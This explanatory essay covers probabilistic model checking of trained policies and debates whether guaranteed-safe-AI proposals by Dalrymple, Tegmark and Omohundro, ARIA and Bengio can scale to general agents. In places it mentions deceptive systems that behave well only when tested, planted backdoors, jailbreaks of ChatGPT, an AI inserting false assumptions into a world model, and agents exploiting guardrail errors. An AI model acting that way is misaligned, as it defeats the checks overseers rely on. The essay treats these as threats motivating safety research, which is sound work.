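# Whether probabilistic verification of learned policies can scale to advanced AI agents

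## How a trained policy is model checked

Probabilistic model checking uses a mathematical model of a system with random behaviour to compute how likely the system is to meet a precisely stated requirement. The field goes back to the 1980s, when computer scientists wanted to establish that randomised algorithms were correct. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces its spread since then to Bluetooth, airbags, pacemakers and spacecraft.

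More recently, researchers have applied model checking to policies. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, here usually a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The agent acts and collects rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to increase them. Rewards influence the agent's behavior but set no hard limit on it. If a robot loses points for each collision and gains points for speed, training may well produce a policy that sometimes collides. Model checking can calculate how likely those collisions are. Some researchers hope to calculate similar probabilities for general AI agents, including agents built on language models. Whether they can depends on details of the method, which are simple enough to follow by hand in small cases.

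### The model and the requirement

Model checking represents the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability for each next state given the current state and action. In a small example from *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021), a robot on a grid that tries to move east succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise stays where it is. A state is usually a short list of numbers. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) models a blood bank that orders platelets, which expire within about five days. Each state records the day of the week, the stock at each of five ages, the order on its way, and whether ordering or demand comes next.

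An MDP does not specify which action the agent takes or assign probabilities to that choice. This unresolved choice is called nondeterminism. A fixed policy removes it by making every choice, so each state has a single probability distribution over next states. The result is a purely random process called the induced Markov chain.

The requirement has to be just as exact. The usual language is probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), in which "the probability of ever crashing is at most 0.02" becomes

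P≤0.02 [ F crash ]

where F means "at some point in the future". The quantity under test is a reachability probability, the probability of ever entering a given set of states. PCTL can also set a deadline ("within 200 steps") or demand that one condition hold until another comes true. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, uses the "until" form for a simulated taxi: until it has finished both of its jobs, it must never carry a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel. One can also leave out the bound and simply ask for the probability.

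The share of states in which a network chooses an optimal action can be a poor guide to whether it meets a requirement. In one run of the taxi example, a network whose weights had been written by a language model met the fuel requirement with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of states. A round of corrections raised that share to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. The few remaining mistakes were on the taxi's route, while most of the earlier ones had been in states it never visited.

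### Building the chain and solving it

One could write out the whole MDP first and apply the policy afterwards. Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, do something more economical, and build only the part of the MDP that the policy can reach:

1. Start from the initial state.
2. Give that state to the policy and read off its action.
3. Look up every next state to which this action can lead, and record it with its probability. Ignore all the other actions.
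4. Repeat for each recorded state that is still unexplored, until nothing new appears.
5. Pass the finished chain to a model checker, which computes the probability.

The exploration can stop early at any state where the answer is already determined, such as a crash, because nothing the policy does afterwards would change the answer.

The last step is to solve a system of linear equations in which each state's unknown is the probability of eventually crashing from there. A crash state gets the value 1, and a state from which no path leads to a crash gets 0. Every other state gets the average of its successors' values, weighted by the probabilities of moving to them. Kwiatkowska and Parker give the general form in *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking*, and they find the zeros by searching the graph of states before solving the equations. Without this search, a goal state that only loops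 back to itself would contribute the equation x = x, which any number satisfies. With the zeros filled in, the system has exactly one solution, and the time to find it grows polynomially with the number of states.

In practice, most tools use value iteration, which repeatedly refines an approximate solution. The plain version can stop too early, so a safety claim should rely on a variant that guarantees its accuracy.

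Three programs recur in this literature. PRISM is a long-established model checker whose input language is now commonly used to write such models. Storm is a newer open-source model checker that reads PRISM's language and does the numerical computation. COOL-MC queries a trained policy's network and builds the induced chain for Storm to check.

### A worked example

For example, an agent might have four states: a start state A, a second state B, a goal state and a crash state. The probability that it ever crashes must be at most 0.02.

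In A the policy moves forward, which takes the agent to B with probability 0.8 and leaves it in A with probability 0.2. In B two actions are available:

| Action in B | Goal | Crash | Back to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Careful | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.29 |

Suppose training has produced a policy that goes fast. The construction starts in A, queries the policy, and records A and B as successors. Only B is new. In B the policy selects "fast", which can lead to the goal, the crash, or back to A. The run ends at the goal or the crash, so there are no more states to add and the chain is complete.

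Write a for the probability of eventually crashing from A, and b for the same probability from B. The goal counts 0 and the crash counts 1, so

a = 0.2a + 0.8b

b = 0.90 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 + 0.05a

The first equation reduces to a = b, because waiting in A delays the agent without changing its probability of eventually crashing. (The delay would matter if the requirement had a deadline, since the probability of crashing from A within two steps is only 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04.) Substituting a = b into the second equation gives 0.95b = 0.05, so b = 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053, and the policy violates the requirement.

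If the policy is instead careful in B, the first equation stays the same and the second becomes b = 0.01 + 0.29a. Then 0.71b = 0.01, so b = 0.01/0.71, or about 0.014, and the policy passes.

The careful action crashes with probability 0.01 on each attempt, but the policy's overall risk is 0.014 because the agent often has to go back and try again. These repeated attempts can change whether the policy passes. If the careful action crashed with probability 0.015 and reached the goal with probability 0.695, its risk per attempt would be below the limit of 0.02, but the total risk would be 0.015/(0.015 + 0.695), or about 0.021, and the policy would fail.

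Simulation would have trouble with a case this close to the limit. A thousand simulated runs of the careful policy produce 14 crashes on average, but anything from about 7 to 21 would be normal, and 21 would look like a violation. Model checking covers all of the infinitely many possible runs, and its result is exact up to numerical error.

The model checker can also run without a policy. It then computes the highest and lowest crash probabilities that any policy could have, which here are 0.053 and 0.014. If the requirement had allowed 0.06, every policy would have passed, and checking the network would have been unnecessary. With a limit of 0.02, the result depends on what the network does in B.

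Some policies choose actions at random. If this one went fast half the time and carefully the other half, its chances in B would be the averages of the two rows: 0.80 for the goal, 0.03 for the crash, and 0.17 for a return to A. The probability of eventually crashing would be 0.03/0.83, or about 0.036. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, build chains this way, weighting each action by the probability that the policy picks it. Keeping only the most likely action in each state is simpler, but it leaves out the risk from rare actions, which adds up when a policy has unlimited time to take them. For a policy trained on a version of the video game Crazy Climber, in which a climber has to avoid falling objects, the simpler method gave a collision probability of 0, while the full calculation gave 1.

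### Why the network's size hardly matters

This procedure gives the network a state and uses the action it returns, without examining the network's internals. A larger network takes longer per query, but if it returns the same actions, the resulting chain is identical.

Other methods analyze the network itself. In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) consider environments whose states vary continuously, where querying the policy in every state is impossible. They group states into regions and translate the network into mathematical constraints to bound what it can do anywhere in a region. This works in environments that the query method cannot handle, but the constraints grow with the size of the network.

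The amount of computation the query method needs depends on how many states the policy can reach. In the platelet study, the full MDP has 1,684,220 states, but the chain for the stockout question has 5,209 because it includes only states reachable under the trained policy. That policy is a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons each. Gross used the chain to compute a 2.9% probability that the blood bank runs out of platelets within 200 steps (100 days). An "until" query then showed that in about half of these cases the stock had not fallen below five units beforehand, so staff watching for low stock would have had no warning.

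In this case the full MDP was still small enough to solve, so the trained policy could be compared with the best possible one, which has a stockout probability of about 3 in 10 billion. By that comparison the trained policy was poor, although verification had given its stockout probability accurately.

How many states this saves depends on the environment. In a task where an agent dodges two moving obstacles on a ten-by-ten grid, Gross and colleagues found that the policy could still reach 1,000,000 of the 1,077,628 states. Building the chain took 52 minutes and checking it took under four. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a system, a problem known as state explosion, so bigger tasks can exhaust the computer's memory and leave the model checker without a verdict. Hensel, Junges and colleagues (2020) list this as one of three possible outcomes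 in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*, along with "the property holds" and "the property is violated".

### What the method takes as given

The method needs a finite model of the environment, a policy that depends only on the current state, and a written requirement. The person who sets up the problem supplies all three, and the method does not check them.

The finite model is the most demanding of these requirements. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the tool, leaves it to the user to make sure that the exploration ends, since a single counter without an upper limit is enough to keep it running forever. The model also needs probabilities. In the platelet model, they reflect demand at one regional blood bank in the Netherlands and may not fit another. A companion study of bridge maintenance, *COOL-MC* (2026), reports a 3.5%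 probability of a safety violation and warns that its transition probabilities are artificial. The 3.5% is correct for the model, but further model checking cannot show how well it applies to real bridges.

The procedure needs only one query per state because the policy is restricted to the present state. In general, a policy may depend on everything that has happened so far. If that dependence is limited, one can include the memory in the state. Suppose the agent in the example goes fast on its first visit to B and carefully on every later one. The model then needs two copies of A and two of B, for before and after that first visit, and the crash probability is 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.014, or about 0.051. Each extra thing the policy remembers multiplies the number of states again. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) uses a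 language model as the policy and keeps this restriction. The prompt described only the current state, and the settings fixed one answer per prompt.

The guarantee covers only what the written requirement states. In the taxi experiments, Gross took six networks that completed two jobs with probability 1 and checked them, unchanged, on three jobs. Four completed the third job with probability 1, and the other two completed it with probability 0. The two-job check could not have revealed the two failures because it stopped at the second job.

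A careful engineer can supply a finite model, a memoryless policy and a written requirement for a task on a grid or for a blood bank's ordering. It is less clear whether anyone can supply them for a general agent.

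## The case that verification can reach advanced agents

Seventeen researchers, among them Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, have argued that guarantees of this kind are within reach for general agents too, given a lot of help from AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave a common name to several existing proposals and set out what they share. A guaranteed safe AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components:

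- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable, or how probable the unacceptable ones may be
- a verifier, which establishes that the system meets the specification according to the world model

Under the definition, the specification should also express how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where it cannot be exact, should err towards including too much.

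In the formal version, a policy π takes the whole history of observations and actions and returns a probability distribution over actions. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next, because the modeller may not know which distribution is right. A specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, and the verifier V computes, bounds or estimates that number. The guarantee holds if V(π, m) falls in a permissible range.

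### Why they want more than testing

Developers mostly judge today's models by testing them. Tests can reveal faults but give weak evidence that none remain. OpenAI examined ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got around the safeguards within a day. Someone could also plant a backdoor that testers would almost certainly not find without the trigger. A deceptive system might recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

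Dalrymple and colleagues grant that testing can yield numerical estimates of failure rates. They write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without its safety driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of covering that distance without a failure, and ruling out that rate with 95% confidence takes about three million failure-free miles. The estimate also stops being valid when conditions change, for example if other drivers get used to self-driving cars and start to cut them off. For an AI agent, conditions will change partly because of AI's own effects on the world, and some users will try to make the agent fail.

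They draw a comparison with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Once engineers had a deeper theory of structures, the rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

### Three scales

Each component can be weaker or stronger, and the paper grades the options by how much safety they would give if they worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
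|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges go by intuition | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people wrote | Natural language, which a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models after a full audit by human experts | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Random tests built from templates |
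| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | Formal logic, with neural networks linking human concepts to physical states | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None needed: the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI writes and people audit | The same search, using the system's internal states as well |
| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | Probabilistic inference that would cover every input if it ran forever |
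| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what a finite run leaves uncovered |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

In the paper, a strong guarantee requires a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10. On the paper's other two scales, some approaches qualify, some fail, and others may qualify depending on how they are implemented. One system can mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser model of the people around it.

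Some specifications are easy, such as a rule that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials, which belongs on level 3. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it. One could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but then the verifier needs a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. A measurable stand-in for harm may work in ordinary situations but stop matching real harm once a capable system optimises against it.

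Model checking a trained policy fits this framework with little adjustment. In the four-state example of the previous section, the MDP is the world model, and it gives a single distribution for each action. The specification is that the probability of ever crashing is at most 0.02, which can be written in PCTL, a language Dalrymple and colleagues name as suitable. The model checker is the verifier, and it gives a guarantee only for the careful policy.

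The PCTL formula is on level 3 of the specification scale, and a solver with guaranteed accuracy is on level 9 of the verifier scale. The MDP is harder to place. The authors put hand-built models, such as those for aircraft controllers, on level 4 or 5, although by their own descriptions those levels call for a proof from physical law or for no model at all. An MDP whose probabilities come from a blood bank's records looks more like level 3, and only if experts have audited it. A high level on one scale does not make up for a low level on another. For example, a level 9 verifier applied to a level 1 simulator gives a sound bound only on what happens in the simulator.

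### Why they expect it to scale

A blood bank's stock is much simpler to model than the world of a household robot or a medical adviser, two of the paper's other examples. The authors think verification can still reach such agents, first because a world model needs only the detail that the specification calls for. Engineers can state what it means for a self-driving car to be safe without defining what its camera software should recognise in every image. The model may also be much simpler than the policy. The rules of chess, for example, fit on a page, far less space than a good player's policy would need. And if the agent may run only for a limited time before someone verifies it again, the model does not have to predict as far ahead.

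Human behavior complicates verification because many specifications depend on it. The proposed solution is to treat it as nondeterministic. The model lists the ways a person might behave, without assigning them probabilities, and the guarantee has to hold for all of them. This keeps the model readable, but it can make the result too pessimistic. Suppose that in the four-state example the careful action crashes with probability 0.01 if a bystander stands still and 0.03 if the bystander steps forward, with the chance of reaching the goal unchanged at 0.70. The verifier has to assume the worse case every time, so the bound becomes 0.03/0.73, or about 0.041, and the policy fails even if bystanders hardly ever step forward.

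Another obstacle is labour, because formal verification has always needed scarce specialists, even for fairly simple software. The proposed solution is to use AI. Language models can write world models as probabilistic programs, which people can then read and audit. They can also propose and criticise specifications, produce cases on which two candidate specifications disagree, and search for proofs. One suggestion is to train a prover that interacts only with a proof checker and a library of formal mathematics, so that it learns little about the outside world and has no way to act on it. The labour required would fall over time, because specifications and methods can be reused for the next system.

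Relying on AI for proofs sounds circular, but the verifier does not have to trust whoever found the proof. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, and a program of a few hundred lines can do it. The four-state example shows the difference on a small scale. Someone claims that the careful policy crashes with probability at most 0.02 and offers a certificate, which assigns the value 0.02 to both A and B, 1 to the crash and 0 to the goal. To check it, one confirms that the average value after each step is no higher than the value before it:

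from A: 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.02

from B: 0.70 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 + 0.29 × 0.02 = 0.0158

Both values are at most 0.02, so the claim holds. A quantity that starts at 0.02 and never rises on average has at most a 0.02 probability of reaching 1. The checker solved no equations, and its result does not depend on where the certificate came from. For the fast policy, the second line comes to 0.051, which is above 0.02, so the certificate fails.

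AI can do much of the work on proofs without anyone having to trust it, because a proof checker can check the results. But the checker only confirms that a claim follows from the world model and the specification, not that either is right. An AI that slips a false assumption into the world model can therefore produce a valid proof of a misleading claim. People still have to audit the model and the specification, so it is important that they can understand both.

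### Does predictability give people a model?

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if AI can become powerful enough to be a serious danger to humanity, a sufficiently accurate world model is possible too. In many of the loss-of-control scenarios that worry them most, an AI devises complicated plans and carries them out reliably, which it could hardly do in a world that nobody can predict. This is their reply to the objection that the world is too complicated to model.

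This seems right about the existence of some model, but an audit requires more. The AI's ability to predict may exist only in a network's weights, and a network that predicts well but isn't readable is the black-box simulator of level 1. An agent can also carry out a long plan without predicting very far. A driver crosses a city by watching the other cars and reacting, without knowing at the start where they will be in half an hour. Someone approving the whole trip in advance would need to know much more. A guarantee also has to cover every route to harm, including harms that nobody planned, while a harmful plan needs only one route that works.

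The authors doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate, and they say such a model would amount to an artificial general intelligence (AGI). They therefore use nondeterminism, which has the drawback shown in the bystander example. They also point out that any strategy for safe AI makes assumptions about the world. A world model at least makes these assumptions explicit, so one can attach an uncertainty to them and track how it accumulates over time. This is an advantage over hidden assumptions, but it gives no reason to expect a tight bound.

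The holders of this position have different ideas about how to get from what an AI knows to something that people can check.

### Tegmark and Omohundro: turn the knowledge into code

*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes replacing most neural networks with ordinary software before deployment. Tegmark and Omohundro think the inner workings of language models are too messy for formal verification. They argue that neural networks are very good at learning, but that ordinary software could run the learned algorithms about as efficiently. AI would discover the algorithms, then either write them as code or let a second AI extract them from the trained network. The code would carry a proof that it meets a specification written by people, and hardware would run only code that has such a proof. For example, a DNA synthesis machine would not operate until it received a proof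 that the requested sequence was safe.

Their evidence was partly a forecast about theorem proving. In 2022 a system at Meta had proved 82.6% of the theorems in a large formal library called Metamath, and they suspected that the field was close to a revolution. That forecast has held up well, and AI provers are now far beyond that level. Progress in extracting algorithms is harder to judge from their evidence. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a small network that learned to add binary numbers. An automated tool turned it into Python code, and a verification language then proved the code correct for all numbers, including ones outside the training data. The example completes every step of the method, but for a simple algorithm with an obvious specification.

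They also make a stronger claim, that provable safety is the only path to controllable AGI. They argue from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms, and from the fact that a computer has finitely many states. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AGI may well find and, if malicious, will use.

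This reasoning works for a fully described finite machine, because a search through all its states would either find a violation or amount to a proof. For a DNA synthesiser in a laboratory, the lack of a proof could mean that the axioms omit some fact that makes the machine safe, or that a proof exists but nobody has found it. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that infrastructure could be safe without anyone having the proof, but they object that people would then have to rely on beliefs and evidence, which a clever adversary can manipulate. The claim is therefore best read as being about guaranteed control. Tegmark concludes from it that building AGI without at least quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, much as selling a drug without data on its side effects is.

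They concede that an AI may need AGI-level intelligence to convert all of its own black-box knowledge into code, and by then it could be too late. Having a separate AI extract the knowledge is meant to avoid this.

### ARIA's gatekeeper: AI drafts and people audit

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded an attempt to put the whole scheme into practice through a £59 million programme. Dalrymple (2024) set out the original plan in *Safeguarded AI*. He wanted a bound that holds for every plausible starting condition in a defined family. Tests cannot provide such a bound, partly because users can build a model into larger programs that call it repeatedly, in arrangements no tester tried.

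The plan was for a "gatekeeper" that would decide whether an AI system could be deployed for a particular task. It had these steps:

1. Fine-tuned frontier models talk with scientists and other experts, read papers and data, and draft a mathematical model of the environment along with a specification.
2. People review every change to the model and the specification, much as programmers review code.
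3. A training loop produces a neural network that does the task and lends itself to verification.
4. Another AI searches for a proof that the network keeps the probability of an unsafe outcome below the limit, whatever the starting condition.
5. A small, formally verified program checks the proof. If it passes, the network goes into use.

The models that help with the first step would have roughly human ability, so that people could keep up with them. The AI in the later steps could be far superhuman.

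Dalrymple's sample specification requires a probability below 1 in 10,000 that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Showing this by testing, with 95% confidence, would take about 30,000 trials with no harm, all under conditions like those of real use. The specification also needs a model of what would have happened if the AI had done nothing, which testers cannot observe directly.

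The programme had a technical area to address each of three doubts: that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, that training AI to meet such a specification would cost too much, and that nobody would use the result. It aimed to show a working system in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid, managing a supply chain or allocating mobile network capacity. Dalrymple's criteria for early applications included a solid scientific understanding of the problem, good measurements, and behaviour that small disturbances do not overwhelm. Success there would show that AI can help to write and verify a large model. It would be weaker evidence about an agent that deals with strangers all day, because the criteria exclude most of what makes that agent hard to model.

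Dalrymple proposed to cover general AI indirectly. If gatekeepers proved effective, the leading developers might agree to use frontier AI only inside such arrangements until the world could defend itself against rogue systems. In his game-theoretic model, whether they would agree depended on how long the restrictions lasted and how much economic value they gave up. He aimed for the restrictions to last less than 15 years, and for the restricted AI to provide more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI during that time. ARIA set aside £18 million for the machine learning but has since moved the money to verification tools, according to Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026.

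### Bengio: bound the harm across many theories

All this assumes that people will eventually approve a particular model. Bengio has worked on what to do when several theories of the world fit the data. Suppose an agent proposes an action and there are ten equally plausible theories. The chance of harm is 1% under nine of them and 60% under the tenth. The average is 6.9%, which is far too low if the tenth theory is correct. Using the highest figure is safe as long as one of the ten is correct, but with thousands of theories, some of them far-fetched, it would rule out nearly every action.

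Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, look for a bound between those extremes. Each theory starts with a prior weight, which Bayes' rule updates to a posterior weight according to how well the theory predicted the data. If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the true theory eventually outweighs all the others. From some point on, the true risk is no greater than the risk predicted by the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted harm. The theorem does not establish when that point comes.

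An agent's observations are not independent, because its own actions influence what it sees next. For this case the paper gives another rule. Rank the theories by posterior weight. Keep a theory if it has at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it, and use the highest harm probability among the theories kept. If

α < δ × (prior weight of the true theory)

then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the set forever, so the bound holds at every step.

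The guarantee holds only when the guardrail is very cautious. In the paper's experiment, an agent had up to 25 pulls on a slot machine with ten arms, and the machine exploded if a payout went over a threshold. There were 1,024 possible reward rules, all equally likely at the start. A guarantee with 95% confidence therefore needs α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, and the theorem gives no guarantee at all when α is above 1/1,024. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely stepped in, and the agent died often. Intermediate values did about as well as a simple average over theories, which has no such guarantee.

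As in the four-state example, risk can build up over a run although the risk of each action is limited. With a limit of 10% per action, the agent often died even when the guardrail used the true reward rule. A 10% risk taken 25 times in a row compounds to 93%.

The theorem requires the true theory to have nonzero prior probability. The slot machine met this condition by design. In the world at large, one of the theories under consideration would have to correctly describe the whole process that generates the data. Bengio and colleagues list this among their open problems and ask whether partial explanations could be enough. Their approach also requires computing the posterior, which is intractable in general. A neural network could approximate it, but an agent might then learn to exploit the network's mistakes.

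Bengio's newest work is about whether one can trust such a network. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build a "Scientist AI" that predicts without pursuing goals and could serve as a guardrail for other AI agents. In Fortune (2026), he said his optimism about a technical solution had risen "by a big margin". *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal argument. The training data would separate "someone wrote that X" from "X", so that the network learns to explain what people say instead of imitating them. Training would never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. When in use, the system would withhold any answer if it estimated that giving the answer would make harm too much more likely than staying silent would.

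The danger is a predictor that hides risks. To bring about a serious harm, it would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way over many questions, and very few of the possible predictors do that by chance. The central result is

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any one level of training error, among predictors picked at random before training. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. For illustration, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both quantities should be small, but they do not give values for a real system, so their argument does not provide a usable probability. They have also given only a list of requirements for the step that separates claims from facts.

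This bound covers hidden goals, but not misuse, honest mistakes, or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. It also measures harm by the posterior rather than by the real world, so even a perfectly honest predictor will miss a hazard if the data contain no sign of it.

The design offers some help with audits, because the predictor can give its reasons as statements in ordinary language that a person could read, each with a probability. Training penalises reasons that do not support the conclusion. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network may still hold beliefs it cannot put into such statements, so the design does not fully solve the problem of finding out everything a model knows. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee", and proposes experiments to test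 those assumptions. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, the system was still being built in November 2026.

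## The case that general agents cannot be verified

The claim that nobody can verify a general agent can mean three things: that no proof is possible, that proofs are possible but require too many resources, or that proofs are possible but concern the wrong thing. A critic can be right about one and wrong about another. Most published criticism of guaranteed safe AI makes the third claim. These critics accept that a verifier can prove statements about a world model, but doubt that such proofs reveal much about the world.

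Two defenders of guaranteed safe AI concede more to its critics than one might expect. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Ammann considered the most substantive critiques to be a 2024 essay by Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Omohundro, Tegmark's co-author on *Provably Safe Systems*, also replied to both in online comments.

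### Dickson: proofs are about symbols

Dickson starts by observing that nobody has proved that a drone will not crash, or that a DNA synthesiser cannot make smallpox. Such proofs would be worth a lot of money, so if they were practical, some should already exist.

Engineers can prove things about software. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to verify the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The guarantee ruled out certain bugs in the program, but it did not cover the physical landing or a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and in one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

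His general argument is that a proof works inside a system of exact rules, while physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of such rules. He expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of an AI's behaviour over short periods.

Omohundro disagrees about physics. He points out that the Standard Model and general relativity together account for every experiment under everyday conditions, and that each branch of engineering has formal models. Others in the discussion object to the step from particles to engineering, because engineers use different approximations for optical fibres, friction and fluids, and fit many of them to measurements instead of deriving them from basic laws. This objection seems right, since complete basic laws help a verifier only if someone can also prove how they constrain the quantities in the safety specification.

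Ammann answers that a model can be sound without being exact. For example, a model may correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. Ammann also gives an example of a useful simplification, Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned in a simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to simulate, but adding three springs to the model was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. However, Ammann notes that this simplification has no certified error bound. The robot is evidence that a simple model can support good performance, but a safety guarantee requires more.

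Dickson also overstates what most advocates want. He describes them as promising failure rates of 0%, but Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a bound on the probability of failure. His objection still partly holds, because a bound of 1 in 10,000 also depends on a sound model.

### Bodies, minds and starting conditions

Dickson thinks the hardest examples involve people. He argues that predicting precisely what a new virus would do to someone would require simulating the virus and the whole body for years. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell of 2 billion atoms.

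A simulation also needs data to start from. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping a millionth of a human brain, and the map takes up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of a whole brain would take up 1.4 million petabytes. The developer of a chatbot that might spread misinformation also would not know whose brain to model, since a user can forward an answer to anyone.

Hatfield-Dodds makes the same complaint about DNA. In his talk he says that proving a sequence safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", because biologists do not yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

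Omohundro replies that he and Tegmark never meant the machine to work out which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show that the machine cannot make anything else, even if an AI tries to subvert it. This is a far easier problem, but Omohundro concedes the biological point by posing it this way, because people would still have to judge which sequences are harmful and the proof would show only that the machine keeps to their list.

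Ammann proposes a more ambitious test to show that a virus cannot infect people. It would compare each viral protein with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model only a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If no viral protein could open a way in, the virus would be judged harmless. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann calls the wider scheme too hard for current technology. The proposal does suggest that whole-body simulation is not the only option, but a test for viral entry would miss another route Dickson mentions, in which someone uses gene editing to insert the sequence into human cells.

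Omohundro has a more general answer to the problem of starting conditions, which is that one can often prove a limit without simulating anything. His example is a mass m on a spring of stiffness k. If x is its distance from the resting point and v its speed, the total energy

½mv² + ½kx²

never changes. The first term cannot be negative, so if the energy at the start is at most E, then x can never exceed √(2E/k). With a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and at most 1 joule of energy, the mass stays within 10 centimetres forever. Nobody has to measure its exact starting position. The certificate in the previous section works in the same way.

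This method depends on finding a suitable quantity. Three bodies moving under gravity also conserve energy, but two of them can fall closer together and release enough energy to throw the third one out, so energy alone doesn't limit how far it goes. Engineers can design a machine so that a useful limit exists, but they can't do the same for the people who interact with it. A commenter under Ammann's post asked how anyone would build a sound approximation of human psychology, or write a specification that forbids an AI from exploiting it.

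Ammann already concedes much of this argument. Ammann's criteria for early applications, like Dalrymple's, favour well-understood fields such as electricity grids. Ammann considers the approach less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, and not promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for safety to be specified formally. Many of the agents that people want to verify work in natural language and deal with individuals, so Ammann's view of those agents is close to Dickson's.

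### Whether better AI would help

Dickson accepts that AI will help find proofs but doubts that it will help enough with models and measurements. He takes AGI to have roughly the ability of a human expert, and human experts have already spent millions of hours on physics, biology and brain scanning. He therefore expects that only a superintelligence could transform the modelling, and that by then it would be too late.

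This argument is stronger for measurement than for modelling. A very large number of AI experts could speed up work that mainly needs expert time, such as turning a textbook into a formal model, but they could not read the state of a brain without instruments to scan it.

The evidence since then supports a narrower version of his view. AI has become very good at proofs, as both sides expected, but is less reliable at deciding what to prove. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 38 studies on checking the plans of language-model agents. When AI translates instructions from ordinary language into formal logic, the result is usually well formed but often differs in meaning from the original. A proof about a mistranslated rule gives false assurance, because the proof checker cannot detect the mistranslation. The survey also finds no single approach that is sound, complete and scalable, connects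 its formal terms to what they mean in the world, and leaves the agent useful.

Ammann relies on human audits here too, and they would catch some mistranslations. But human attention then limits how much of the world can be covered, however fast the AI writes.

### Whether the proof is about this machine

Dickson asks how a buyer given a correct proof about a DNA synthesiser could know that the machine on the bench is the one the proof describes. The machine might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor. A full inspection would mean taking it apart and comparing it with confidential designs, and somebody could alter it the next day. The user of an online chatbot cannot inspect anything, and so cannot tell whether the proof applies to the system that is answering. Dickson concludes that such guarantees would need intensive and continuous physical inspection.

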